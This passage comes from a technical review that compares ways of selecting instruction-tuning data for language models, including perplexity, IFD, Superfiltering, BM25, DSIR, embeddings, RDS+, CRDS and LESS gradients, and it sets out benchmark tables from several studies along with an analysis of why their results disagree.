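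Zhang and Gross justify the changing rule by maximising the expected usefulness of the selected examples, minus a penalty for departing from the pool's own distribution of scores. The best distribution is then

$$Q^*(s)\propto P(s)\,e^{u(s)/\lambda}$$

where $P$ is the distribution of scores in the pool, $u(s)$ is the usefulness of an example with score $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula doesn't specify $u$, so it is compatible with almost any choice. The case for the rule rests on experiments.

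The table shows accuracy after training three instruction-tuned Llama models on 10% of the training problems for each benchmark. MATH consists of competition problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Random | Middle perplexity | Top perplexity | PPL-Factory | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 35.9 | 35.0 | 31.9 | 36.3 | 39.9 |
| | MATH | 19.8 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 62.6 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 62.8 | 61.9 |
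| | MATH | 28.8 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 64.7 | 65.1 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| | MATH | 35.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 36.2 |

Plain perplexity scored lower than random selection in most rows of the table. PPL-Factory beat random selection in all six rows, by 1.5 points on average, although three of the margins were below half a point. In a separate comparison with other methods, Zhang and Gross report 70.2 instead of 67.3 for the 8B model on GSM8K with the same share of data. That 2.9-point difference is larger than any of the GSM8K gains in the table.

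PPL-Factory has no query set. It selected examples from each benchmark's own training problems, so every candidate was already relevant. In a mixed pool, the middle of the score range would contain chat and translation as well as arithmetic.

### Instruction-following difficulty

A high loss may come from the answer itself, for instance an unusual name, rather than from the difficulty of the instruction. IFD corrects for this by comparing the loss on the answer with and without the instruction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define it as

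$$\text{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\ell(y\mid x)}{\ell(y)}$$

where both losses are averages over the tokens of the answer $y$. If an answer has a loss of 1.2 with its instruction and 2.0 alone, its IFD is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. Later papers, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, divide perplexities instead, which gives $e^{1.2}/e^{2.0}=0.45$ for the same answer. The choice can change the ranking:

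| Answer | Loss with instruction | Loss alone | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| G | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| H | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

F ranks above G when the score uses losses and below G when it uses perplexities. The ratio of perplexities depends only on the difference between the two losses, so a predictable answer like G, which has little loss to remove, scores close to 1.

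In both versions, a value near 1 means that the instruction barely helps the model predict the answer. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the instruction is difficult, and they select the examples with the highest scores below 1. A score above 1 means that the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, as with H. Since extra context should normally help, they conclude that the answer doesn't fit the instruction and drop the example. An example at 0.99 therefore ranks among the most valuable and one at 1.01 is dropped, even though IFD can't distinguish a demanding instruction from a slightly irrelevant answer.

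Computing the score takes two forward passes, the second over the answer alone. The original procedure also needs a short warm-up. It sorts the instructions into 100 clusters by their hidden states and trains the model for one epoch on ten examples from each cluster. A warm-up on about 300 examples worked as well as one on 1,000.

Li and colleagues tested IFD mainly on chat quality. They fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and compared the result with the official model trained on all of Alpaca. Human judges preferred the selected-data model on 49 of 100 instructions and the full-data model on 26, with 25 ties. Models trained on the lowest-scoring examples did worst, and models trained on random subsets of 5% to 15% also did worse than the full-data model.

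However, accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge questions, fell from 41.7 with all of Alpaca to 36.5 with the selected 5%. With a second fine-tuning dataset, WizardLM, it fell from 37.8 to 33.1.

The selected examples suggest why. The most common instructions in the top 5% of Alpaca asked for a story, a list or an explanation of a concept, while those in the bottom 5% asked the model to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence. An instruction to write a story helps little in predicting one particular story, because many others would also fit. An instruction to edit a sentence helps much more, because the edited sentence is mostly copied from the instruction. Questions about a passage are similar, because the passage contains the answer. IFD would therefore tend to reject such questions, which are the kind of example that a developer targeting TyDiQA needs.

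### Superfiltering

*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the seven-billion-parameter scoring model with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and dropped the warm-up. It scored each example by the ratio of perplexities and selected the examples with the highest scores below 1. Scoring Alpaca took 8 minutes instead of 161.

GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B gave similar rankings overall, with a Spearman correlation between 0.68 and 0.80 on three datasets. The rankings differed more at the top, where the examples are selected. At a 5% budget, the two models' selections had only 24% to 42% of their examples in common.

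The evidence again comes mainly from chat. GPT-4 judged answers from a model trained on selected data against those from a model trained on all of Alpaca. The score is 1 + (wins − losses) / total comparisons, so a score of 1 means equal wins and losses.

| Selection for Llama-2-7B | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Top perplexity, GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| IFD, GPT-2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
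| IFD, Llama-2-7B | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

GPT-2 selected better data than random choice, and Llama-2-7B selected better data still. The MMLU score fell again, from 47.0 with all the data to 45.2 with the 5% that GPT-2 selected, but for Llama-2-13B it rose from 54.1 to 55.8.

The chat result held up when Yuan and colleagues retested Superfiltering as a baseline for GradFiltering, using newer judges, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B. On a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models scored 1.15, 1.04 and 1.03 when trained on the 5%, 10% and 15% of examples that Superfiltering selected, and 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99 when trained on random subsets of the same sizes. Both papers test how to shrink a general chat dataset, and neither tests Superfiltering for selecting examples for a target task.

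### Counting words: BM25 and DSIR

BM25, a standard formula from search engines, scores a candidate by the words it shares with a query. For query $q$ and candidate $z$,

$$\text{BM25}(q,z)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w+k\,(1-b+b\,L/\bar L)}$$

Here $f_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the candidate, $L$ is the candidate's length and $\bar L$ is the average length in the pool. The constants $k$ and $b$ are often near 1.5 and 0.75. The factor $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight and is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the pool size to the number of examples that contain $w$. In a pool of 200,000, a word found in half of the examples gets a weight of 0.7 and a word found in 20 gets 9.2.

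The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a candidate of average length, one occurrence of a word counts as 1, two as 1.43 and ten as 2.17. The length term stops long candidates from scoring highly just because they contain more words.

Yin and Rush average the BM25 scores over the query set. The calculation needs only a CPU and takes almost no compute. It can find candidates on the same topic or in the same language, but not those that express the same idea in other words. It also cannot match an English question about a date in a passage with a Bengali one that requires the same skill.

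DSIR (Data Selection with Importance Resampling), which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares word frequencies across the whole target. It counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, known as n-grams, in the target text and in the pool. Each candidate then gets the weight

$$w(z)=\prod_{g\in z}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(g)}{p_{\text{pool}}(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the candidate's n-grams. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of the target's n-grams and one in 100,000 of the pool's, each occurrence multiplies the weight by 100. DSIR draws the training set at random according to these weights, which keeps some variety in it.

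Like BM25, DSIR needs only counting. It can detect a style or format that no single query example shows clearly, but it ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs. It was designed for choosing pretraining text, where a target such as Wikipedia contains plenty of words to count. Eight arithmetic problems contain only a few hundred words, so most n-grams in a candidate never occur in the query set and their estimated target frequencies are little more than guesses.

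### Text embeddings

An embedding model learns to turn texts with related meanings into similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and the query's. This score can therefore match a question about cars with one about automobiles, which BM25 would miss.

Yin and Rush use a version of GTR, an embedding model with 220 million parameters. They estimate that it needs about 160 billion operations per example, 35 times fewer than computing perplexity with Llama-2-7B. Its selections overlapped heavily with BM25's, and the two methods performed similarly.

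Embeddings describe the text but not what the target model has yet to learn from it. A correct solution has nearly the same embedding as a copy with one wrong digit, and a problem the model can already solve has nearly the same embedding as a similar one it can't.

### RDS+: the model's own hidden states

RDS+ takes its vectors from an ordinary language model instead of a separate embedding model. Ivison and colleagues run the whole example, instruction and answer, through the model and average the hidden states $h_i$ of the last layer:

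$$e=\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}j}$$

For an example of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because a language model processes text from left to right, so the first hidden state reflects one token and the last reflects the whole text. In a long example, the second half gets about three quarters of the weight. The score is the cosine similarity between two such weighted averages of hidden states, and round-robin selection builds the training set.

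The weighting made a small difference. With 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, RDS+ averaged 46.4 over seven benchmarks, compared with 45.8 for equal weights and 45.4 for the last token alone. Leaving out the answers reduced the average to 43.2, while leaving out the instructions reduced it only to 45.1. Ivison and colleagues chose the final version of RDS+ using the same benchmarks, so its average may be slightly inflated.

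The main results come from one Llama-2-7B training run per target, each on 10,000 selected examples. The benchmark columns refer to the full pool of 5.8 million examples.

| Score | SQuAD | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average of seven, 5.8 million | Average of seven, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.6 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| Top perplexity | 74.4 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| Middle perplexity | 82.3 | 14.9 | 12.5 | 38.9 | 39.4 |
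| IFD | 46.6 | 13.0 | 44.6 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| NV-Embed | 88.8 | 23.1 | 10.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| GTR | 88.3 | 29.9 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 42.1 |
| RDS+ | 88.5 | 33.9 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 46.4 |

As its Alpaca results would suggest, IFD tripled the chat score and nearly halved the score on SQuAD, where the answer is in the passage. According to a chart of the selected data, IFD favoured ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and top perplexity favoured FLAN, whose answers are short. (The paper's text swaps these two, but the AlpacaEval scores fit the chart.) An average over few tokens is more likely to be extreme, which may be why short answers fill the top of a perplexity ranking.

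RDS+ and GTR selected better data from a larger pool, while perplexity and IFD selected worse data. RDS+ and GTR use the query set, so they can find closer matches when there are more candidates. Perplexity and IFD ignore it and pick more extreme examples as the pool grows. NV-Embed is an exception. Although it led a public ranking of embedding models at the time, the much smaller GTR selected better data from the full pool.

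The random baseline is weak for chat because most of the pool isn't chat. Sampling equally from each source raised the AlpacaEval score to 29.0 and the average to 41.1. RDS+ still had a 9.4-point higher average, though nearly two thirds of that lead came from AlpacaEval and GSM8K.

RDS+ also worked for several tasks at once. Its round-robin selection for seven tasks averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the curated Tulu 2 mixture of the same size and 47.5 for a balanced random sample. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the benchmark queries with prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, the average was still 50.4. With the newer Tulu 3 data and Llama-3.1-8B, however, Arena Hard queries gave only 67.3, compared with 76.1 for benchmark queries and about 74.7 for random data.

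Computing each vector takes one forward pass, and the selection model can be small. In a test with eight selection models and eight target models, data selected by Qwen2.5-1.5B gave an average score of 61.9. Data selected by Llama-2-7B, the best selector, gave 63.0, and data selected by Llama-2-70B gave 62.4.

Unlike LESSER's features, hidden states don't record the model's prediction errors, so RDS+ can't tell whether the model already gets an example right.

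### CRDS: compressed hidden states

Shu and colleagues argue that hidden states are highly redundant. When they kept only the sign of each number in the pool's vectors, the selection barely changed. Their method, CRDS (Compressed Representation Data Selection), has two versions.

CRDS-R uses hidden states from several layers instead of one. It takes those of the last 18 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, shortens each to an eighteenth of its length by random projection, and joins the results into a vector as long as a single layer's hidden state.

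CRDS-W keeps the last layer and applies whitening. If $\bar e$ is the average vector of the pool, and $U$ and $\Lambda$ contain the directions in which the vectors vary and the variance along each, the new vector is

$$\tilde e=(e-\bar e)\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

Suppose two examples have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the pool's average is (10, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.98 because both contain the large component that all examples share. Subtracting the average changes the vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Next, dividing by the spread in each direction stops a few high-variance directions from dominating the comparison. CRDS-W estimates the average and the spread from 500,000 examples and keeps 512 or 1,024 of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions.

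Like RDS+, both versions take one forward pass per example, and they add little computation beyond that. The table shows averages over GSM8K, MMLU, BBH and the Python benchmark MBPP. Shu and colleagues selected from a pool of two million examples and trained Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, five times for each result.

| Selection | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.6 | 82.6 |
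| Middle perplexity | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| RDS+ | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| CRDS-R | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| CRDS-W | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Full pool | 83.3 | 83.3 |

RDS+ had a large lead on the Tulu 2 pool, but here it did no better than random selection. This pool is already balanced and of high quality, so a random 3.5% comes within a point of the full data, which leaves little for selection to improve.

CRDS-W's lead of 1.4 points over random selection is probably somewhat inflated, because Shu and colleagues tried both vector lengths and report the better result. They also describe using the test questions themselves, without the answers, as queries. A developer with eight or nine examples would have much less to match against.

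### Perplexity after tuning on the query set

Perplexity scores can also reflect the target task. Yin and Rush first fine-tune the scoring model on the query set, then compute every candidate's perplexity under the tuned model. They select the candidates with the highest perplexity for BBH and those with mid-range perplexity for MMLU. Scoring each candidate still takes one forward pass, and tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred examples adds little compute.

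A model tuned on the queries should assign a lower loss to text that resembles them, so selecting the candidates with the highest perplexity favours those unlike the queries. A candidate's perplexity after tuning also depends mostly on how predictable it was before. Suppose training on the queries lowers one candidate's loss from 2.0 to 1.5 and leaves another's at 1.5. Both end with a perplexity of 4.5, but only the first is related to the target.

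The fall in a candidate's loss after tuning on the query set is more informative than the final loss. Because an inner product is symmetric, the one-step influence formula implies that a small step of gradient descent on a query should lower a candidate's loss by about as much as a step on the candidate would lower the query's. Two forward passes per candidate, one before the step and one after it, can therefore estimate plain gradient influence without computing any candidate's gradient. Like the inner product, the estimate is biased towards short answers, and it becomes less accurate if tuning on the query set moves the model far. Perplexity under the tuned model uses only the second loss, so it can't separate influence from ordinary difficulty.

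## Gradient scores and cheap scores in the same experiments

Gradient features take much more compute than hidden states or word counts, so a developer needs evidence that they select better data. Three groups have compared the two kinds of score by training Llama-2-7B on data chosen with each. LESS, which uses gradients, did clearly better in 2024, hidden states had the best average in 2025, and in 2026 the best method depended on the task and the pool of candidate examples.

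### LESS against word counts and last-token hidden states

Xia and colleagues compared LESS with BM25, DSIR and hidden-state similarity, selecting 5% of their pool with each method. For the hidden-state baseline, they represented each example by the last layer's vector for its last token. They scored candidates with the same formula they used for gradients, including the maximum over subtasks.

| How the 5% was chosen | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
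|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 |
| Last-token hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |

LESS beat the best alternative by 2.6 points on MMLU, 3.5 on TyDiQA and 1.7 on BBH. Of the scores that take less compute, only BM25 did at least as well as random selection. On BBH, models tuned on examples selected by DSIR or by hidden states scored below the untuned model's 38.3.

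Xia and colleagues attribute DSIR's failure to the small query set. DSIR sorts n-grams into a fixed number of buckets and counts how many fall into each. A few query examples leave most buckets empty when there are many, but using fewer buckets makes unrelated n-grams share a count. DSIR also tended to choose short texts.

As the Bengali query showed, BM25 and hidden states both selected examples that matched a query's language more than its task. The hidden-state baseline may also have had a technical handicap. Xia and colleagues give its vector length as 2,048, half that of a Llama-2-7B hidden state.

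### Scores without a target against random choice

The 2024 comparison left out perplexity, IFD and other scores that ignore the query set. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2025) tested four selection strategies of this kind against random selection but included no gradient method. One strategy kept the examples that GPT-3.5 rated highest, another kept those with the longest responses, and a third used IFD with its warm-up. The fourth, DEITA, combines a trained quality scorer with a check that each new example differs from those already selected.

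They fine-tuned the original LLaMA-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples selected from four pools, which ranged in size from 15,000 to 196,000 examples. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random selection in every setting. The rankings were unstable. On Dolly, IFD was the best strategy with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who relied on a trial with 5,000 would have chosen the worst strategy for 10,000.

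The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Diddee and Ippolito found that random selection did worst on every pool on MMLU alone, but was competitive on an average of seven tasks. The MMLU differences were small. At a budget of 1,000, the scores they list for three of the strategies all lie between 34.3 and 35.4 across four pools and three training configurations. Results on AlpacaEval hardly correlated with those on IFEval, which checks whether a response meets explicit requirements, and the correlation was almost negative at the largest budget. Training on the whole pool beat every selection on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction.

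The strategies did identify some useful data. When Diddee and Ippolito removed every example that any strategy had chosen and sampled from the rest, models trained on that sample usually did worse than all the others. An ordinary random sample includes some of the useful examples, which may partly explain why it is hard to beat.

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed LESS) replicated several methods in which a model scores its own data, on pools of around a million examples. They concluded that random selection is almost all a developer needs. These results concern general instruction following, where no single benchmark defines success. Diddee and Ippolito themselves suggest that selection is more useful when the developer knows the target task.

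### RDS+ ahead on average, LESS ahead on TyDiQA

Ivison and colleagues compared both kinds of score on seven known targets. For each target, they selected 10,000 examples from their 200,000-example sample of the Tulu 2 sources, using round-robin selection for every score that compares candidates with queries. The table orders the tasks from the one where LESS beats RDS+ by the most to the one where it trails by the most. "Balanced random" takes as close to equal numbers from each source as possible.

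| Score | TyDiQA | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 52.3 | 20.9 | 47.0 | 42.7 | 88.2 | 42.3 | 31.8 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 57.5 | 21.5 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 84.7 | 37.9 | 19.6 | 44.2 |
| NV-Embed | 52.3 | 19.9 | 46.9 | 42.4 | 88.3 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| Balanced random | 50.7 | 16.6 | 45.4 | 40.7 | 80.6 | 33.2 | 27.9 | 42.2 |
| GTR | 52.4 | 20.2 | 47.1 | 42.4 | 88.3 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 42.1 |
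| Random | 52.7 | 17.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 | 83.5 | 18.4 | 27.0 | 40.9 |
| Middle perplexity | 53.6 | 15.5 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 81.6 | 12.9 | 25.7 | 39.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 17.5 | 42.6 | 39.1 | 57.9 | 45.9 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Top perplexity | 46.9 | 9.9 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 77.6 | 4.3 | 20.3 | 34.2 |

LESS had the best score on TyDiQA by almost four points and on GSM8K by a little over half a point. IFD scored best on AlpacaEval, but 14 points below random selection on TyDiQA and more than 25 points below it on SQuAD.

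RDS+ led LESS by 2.2 points on average, and nearly four fifths of that lead came from Codex. Without Codex, RDS+ would average 48.9 and LESS 48.4. The Codex gap of 12.2 points amounts to about 18 of the 148 test problems. Ivison and colleagues trained one model for each result, except for the random baselines, which they averaged over three models. LESS's score on code, seven points below random selection, may therefore reflect a real weakness, perhaps its preference for short examples, or may be partly due to an unlucky run.

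The result also depends on which benchmarks are averaged. On MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, the three that Xia and colleagues used, LESS averaged 48.7 in this experiment, compared with 47.3 for both RDS+ and GTR and 46.7 for random selection. LESS still leads on these three, though by a smaller margin than Xia and colleagues reported, and its lead comes entirely from TyDiQA.

### Millions of candidates and several targets

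The experiments on the full pool of 5.8 million examples don't include LESS, so they show only that RDS+ does best at this scale among scores that take less compute than LESS.

About 85% of what RDS+ gained from the larger pool came from GSM8K and AlpacaEval, probably because that pool has more examples that closely match them. For example, the full pool has about 100,000 ShareGPT conversations. If the smaller sample kept the same proportions, it had only about 3,400, too few for a selection of 10,000 examples for a chat benchmark like AlpacaEval.

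LESS might have benefited from the larger pool too. On TyDiQA, it scored 57.5 with 200,000 candidates, while the best score any method reached with 5.8 million was 54.9, by RDS+. However, the larger pool lowered GTR's score on this task from 52.4 to 45.5.

LESS is also missing from the multi-task experiment, in which Ivison and colleagues selected one set of 326,000 examples from the full pool for all seven target tasks. The table shows three of these tasks and the average over all seven.

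| Training set | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 35.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 |
| Tulu 2 mixture, curated by people | 22.7 | 86.9 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| GTR | 32.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| Balanced random | 21.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| NV-Embed | 28.7 | 89.1 | 17.9 | 45.3 |
| Random | 18.0 | 81.5 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Middle perplexity | 13.3 | 86.2 | 20.7 | 41.3 |
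| Top perplexity | 10.5 | 80.3 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 21.8 | 17.0 | 57.4 | 35.7 |

Only RDS+ and GTR beat balanced random selection. IFD again had the best chat score, but its SQuAD score fell to 17. RDS+ beat the curated mixture overall because of GSM8K. On the other six tasks, the curated mixture averaged 53.9 and RDS+ averaged 53.5.

The choice of queries also mattered. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the benchmark queries with user requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the RDS+ average fell to 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection.

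In the experiment with the newer Tulu 3 data, the official Tulu 3 mixture averaged 73.3, less than RDS+ (76.1) and both random baselines (74.6 and 74.7). However, the official mixture includes about 111,000 examples from three datasets meant to teach safe behaviour and appropriate refusals, which none of the seven benchmarks measures.

### One selection rule for all features

Nayak and colleagues designed their 2026 comparison to isolate the effect of the features. They computed LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and GTR embeddings for almost the same 200,000 examples, applied round-robin selection to each, and trained three Llama-2-7B models for every combination of feature, task and budget.

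LESS did best by a clear margin on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ did best on GSM8K at every budget from 500 to 10,000. On Codex, RDS+ and random selection were close, and random selection became harder to beat as the budget grew. On TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, random subsets also often caught up with several of the selection methods at larger budgets.

When each method selected 10,000 examples, the RDS+ and GTR selections shared more examples with each other than either did with the gradient-based LESS selection. This fits the idea that RDS+ and GTR mainly select similar text.

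Part of the experiment casts some doubt on the size of LESS's lead at small budgets. Nayak and colleagues also put the candidates in round-robin order, divided them into ten groups and trained on the first 500 examples of each. The first 500 in the closest group should be the same examples selected with a budget of 500, yet GTR did better than LESS on four of the five tasks in that test.

LESS still did best on most of the target tasks when Nayak and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B-Base and Olmo-3-7B). But the overall difference can be very small. In the LESSER experiments, which used the same kind of pool and the same rule, RDS+ scored 54.3 and LESS scored 54.1 at a budget of 5,000.

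The ranking changed when Nayak and colleagues repeated all the experiments, with five models, on a pool of 200,000 Dolci Instruct examples that don't require external tools. RDS+ and GTR now often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, but LESS still did best on TyDiQA with every model. Random selection was again competitive at the larger budgets.

*Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) ran a smaller comparison of LESS, text embeddings and hidden states with Llama-2-7B. The pool had a single source, Alpaca-GPT4, whose answers all come from GPT-4. LESS did well on the tasks it selected for, scoring 48.1 on MMLU. The paper argues that the benefits of its own method, which selects by neuron activity, carry over better to tasks that were not the target. That is useful for a general assistant but matters less to a developer with one task.

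### Why the studies disagree

The three main comparisons differ in almost everything except the model.

| | 2024 (LESS ahead) | 2025 (RDS+ ahead) | 2026 (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 270,000 examples from four sources | 200,000 from the Tulu 2 sources | Almost the same 200,000, then Dolci Instruct |
| Budget | 13,533 | 10,000 | 500 to 10,000 |
| Hidden states | Last token | Weighted average | Weighted average |
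| Selection rule | Maximum over subtasks | Round-robin | Round-robin |
| Final training | LoRA, four epochs | All weights, two epochs | Same settings as 2025 |
| Runs per result | Three (BM25: one) | One (random: three) | Three |
| Targets | MMLU, TyDiQA, BBH | The same three and four others | BBH, TyDiQA, GSM8K, Codex, MMLU-Pro |

On the average of MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, LESS scored 6.5 points higher than last-token hidden states in 2024, but only 1.3 points higher than RDS+ in 2025. With the other four benchmarks included in the 2025 average, LESS scored 2.2 points lower than RDS+. The added benchmarks therefore account for 3.5 points of the 8.7-point change, and differences in method, data and chance account for the other 5.2.

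Switching from the last token's hidden state to a weighted average of hidden states explains only a small part of the reversal. The last-token version, which did worse than random selection in 2024, still averaged 45.4 in 2025, compared with 44.2 for LESS.

Xia and colleagues selected examples with the maximum rule for both gradients and hidden states, and the rule may have hurt hidden states more. Hidden-state scores are sensitive to the selection rule, since RDS+ lost three points in the multi-task experiment without round-robin selection. Nobody has tested RDS+ with both rules on the original LESS pool, so the size of the effect is unknown.

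Text similarity can find close matches only if the pool contains them. Xia and colleagues describe their pool as having no obvious examples from the target domains of their three main benchmarks. Selecting from such a pool means finding useful training data that looks different from the queries, which is what gradients are supposed to do. The Tulu 2 sources, by contrast, include a dataset of coding instructions, which RDS+ selected from heavily for Codex, and step-by-step reasoning examples, which it selected from heavily for GSM8K. Gu and colleagues say that text similarity captures content but is less closely tied to how training changes the model, while gradients capture the effect of an update but are also sensitive to wording.

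Dolci Instruct fits this account. It covers mathematics and code broadly, and Codex, GSM8K and BBH were the benchmarks where the low-compute features caught up. It is also well curated, which makes a random sample a stronger baseline.

Xia et al. and Ivison et al. both selected 5% of their pools, which came to similar numbers of examples, so the selection budget can't explain why their results differ. The budget matters more within the 2026 results, where the gains over random selection tend to shrink as it grows.

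All three main results come from Llama-2-7B. Newer models differ mainly in that fine-tuning has no room to improve them on some tasks. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base did best without fine-tuning.

The use of LoRA or full fine-tuning is a more plausible explanation. Diddee and Ippolito found no clear correlation between IFEval results with LoRA and those with full fine-tuning, so a ranking of selection methods from one may not hold for the other. LESS computes its gradients on LoRA parameters, so it might suit LoRA training better. But in 2026 it led on three of five tasks under the training settings that Ivison and colleagues had used, so full fine-tuning alone can't have caused its lower average in 2025.

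Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results gives some idea of how much chance matters, because the pool, rule, model and largest budget are nearly identical. The two studies share four targets. On BBH, RDS+ was ahead by 0.9 points in 2025, but LESS did best in 2026. On GSM8K, LESS was ahead by 0.6 points in 2025, but RDS+ did best in 2026. On Codex, RDS+ beat random selection by 4.8 points in 2025, but the two were close in 2026. Only the TyDiQA result, where LESS led RDS+ by 5.2 points in 2025, stayed the same. Small differences, such as the number of LESS checkpoints (three in 2025, four in 2026), may have contributed, but a lead of less than a point from single runs is evidently unreliable.

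### Why TyDiQA favours gradients

LESS beat the low-compute features on TyDiQA in all three studies and on all three pools. One possible reason is the preference for short answers, since TyDiQA rewards answers that exactly match a few words of the passage. But SQuAD also requires short answers from a passage, and LESS scored 84.7 on it while RDS+ and both embedding models scored about 88.

The main difference between the two benchmarks is language. A search for similar text can find English questions about passages when given an English SQuAD query, but a Bengali query returns other Bengali text, whatever the task. Gradient similarity can match the Bengali query to an English example that requires the same skill, as with the Dolly example that LESS ranked first. This explanation fits the results, but testing it directly would require translating the Bengali questions into English and repeating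 the selection for both versions. If it is right, gradients should have the largest advantage when the pool contains examples that require the same skill as the query but differ from it in language or style.

### What open post-training projects do

There is only indirect evidence on whether developers of open models use these methods. Ivison and colleagues list how many examples the official Tulu 3 mixture takes from each source. It includes all 149,960 examples of one synthetic mathematics set, 100,000 of 235,028 WildChat conversations and 50,000 of 2.6 million examples from OpenMathInstruct 2. The round numbers suggest that the developers set a quota for each source, but they don't show how the developers chose examples within a source.

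Nayak and colleagues describe Dolci Instruct, the Olmo 3 instruction data, as a mix of synthetic and curated examples that builds on the Tulu mixtures. They say that careful experimentation has greatly improved post-training and that research interest in automatic selection is growing. Neither group mentions the Tulu 3 or Olmo 3 developers using LESS, RDS+, perplexity or IFD to build their data, although Hamish Ivison is an author of both model reports. RDS+ beat the official Tulu 3 mixture on the seven benchmarks, but so did a random sample, so that result alone gives developers little reason to replace quotas with example-level scores.

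## Whether a lower target loss means better task performance

Gradient methods select training examples to lower the loss on the query examples, but a developer wants correct answers to new questions. The query examples are only a small sample of the task, so a model can improve on them without improving on the rest. Loss also measures the probability the model assigns to one reference answer, while benchmarks score the answer the model generates.

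The first gap arises because the query set is a small sample of the task. Suppose two training sets give models whose average losses on the whole task differ by 0.05, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. Over nine query examples, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√9 = 0.05, so the query set would rank the two models in the wrong order about 16% of the time. With 81 examples, as in BBH, the chance is about 0.1%. Selection adds a bias, because it favors candidates that suit the particular examples in the query set.

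The second gap would remain even with unlimited query examples. Suppose two models answer two multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| Model | Probability of correct option, question 1 | Probability of correct option, question 2 | Average loss | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1 |

The first model splits the remaining probability evenly, so it chooses the correct option both times. The second model gives 0.45 to a wrong option on question 2, so it gets only one answer right, even though its loss is much lower.

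### Sorting the pool into tenths

Nayak and colleagues measured both loss and accuracy in their test of ten groups. They put the pool in round-robin order, divided it into tenths, and trained Llama-2-7B on the first 500 examples of each tenth. For TyDiQA, the closest group consists of the best 55 or 56 matches for each of the nine queries. The next group starts after about the first 2,200 matches for each query.

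With LESS gradients, the query loss rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest, and the closest group had the lowest loss on all five tasks. With RDS+ hidden states and GTR embeddings, the loss did not reliably rise with distance. The group farthest from the queries even had the lowest loss on BBH with RDS+ and on MMLU-Pro with GTR.

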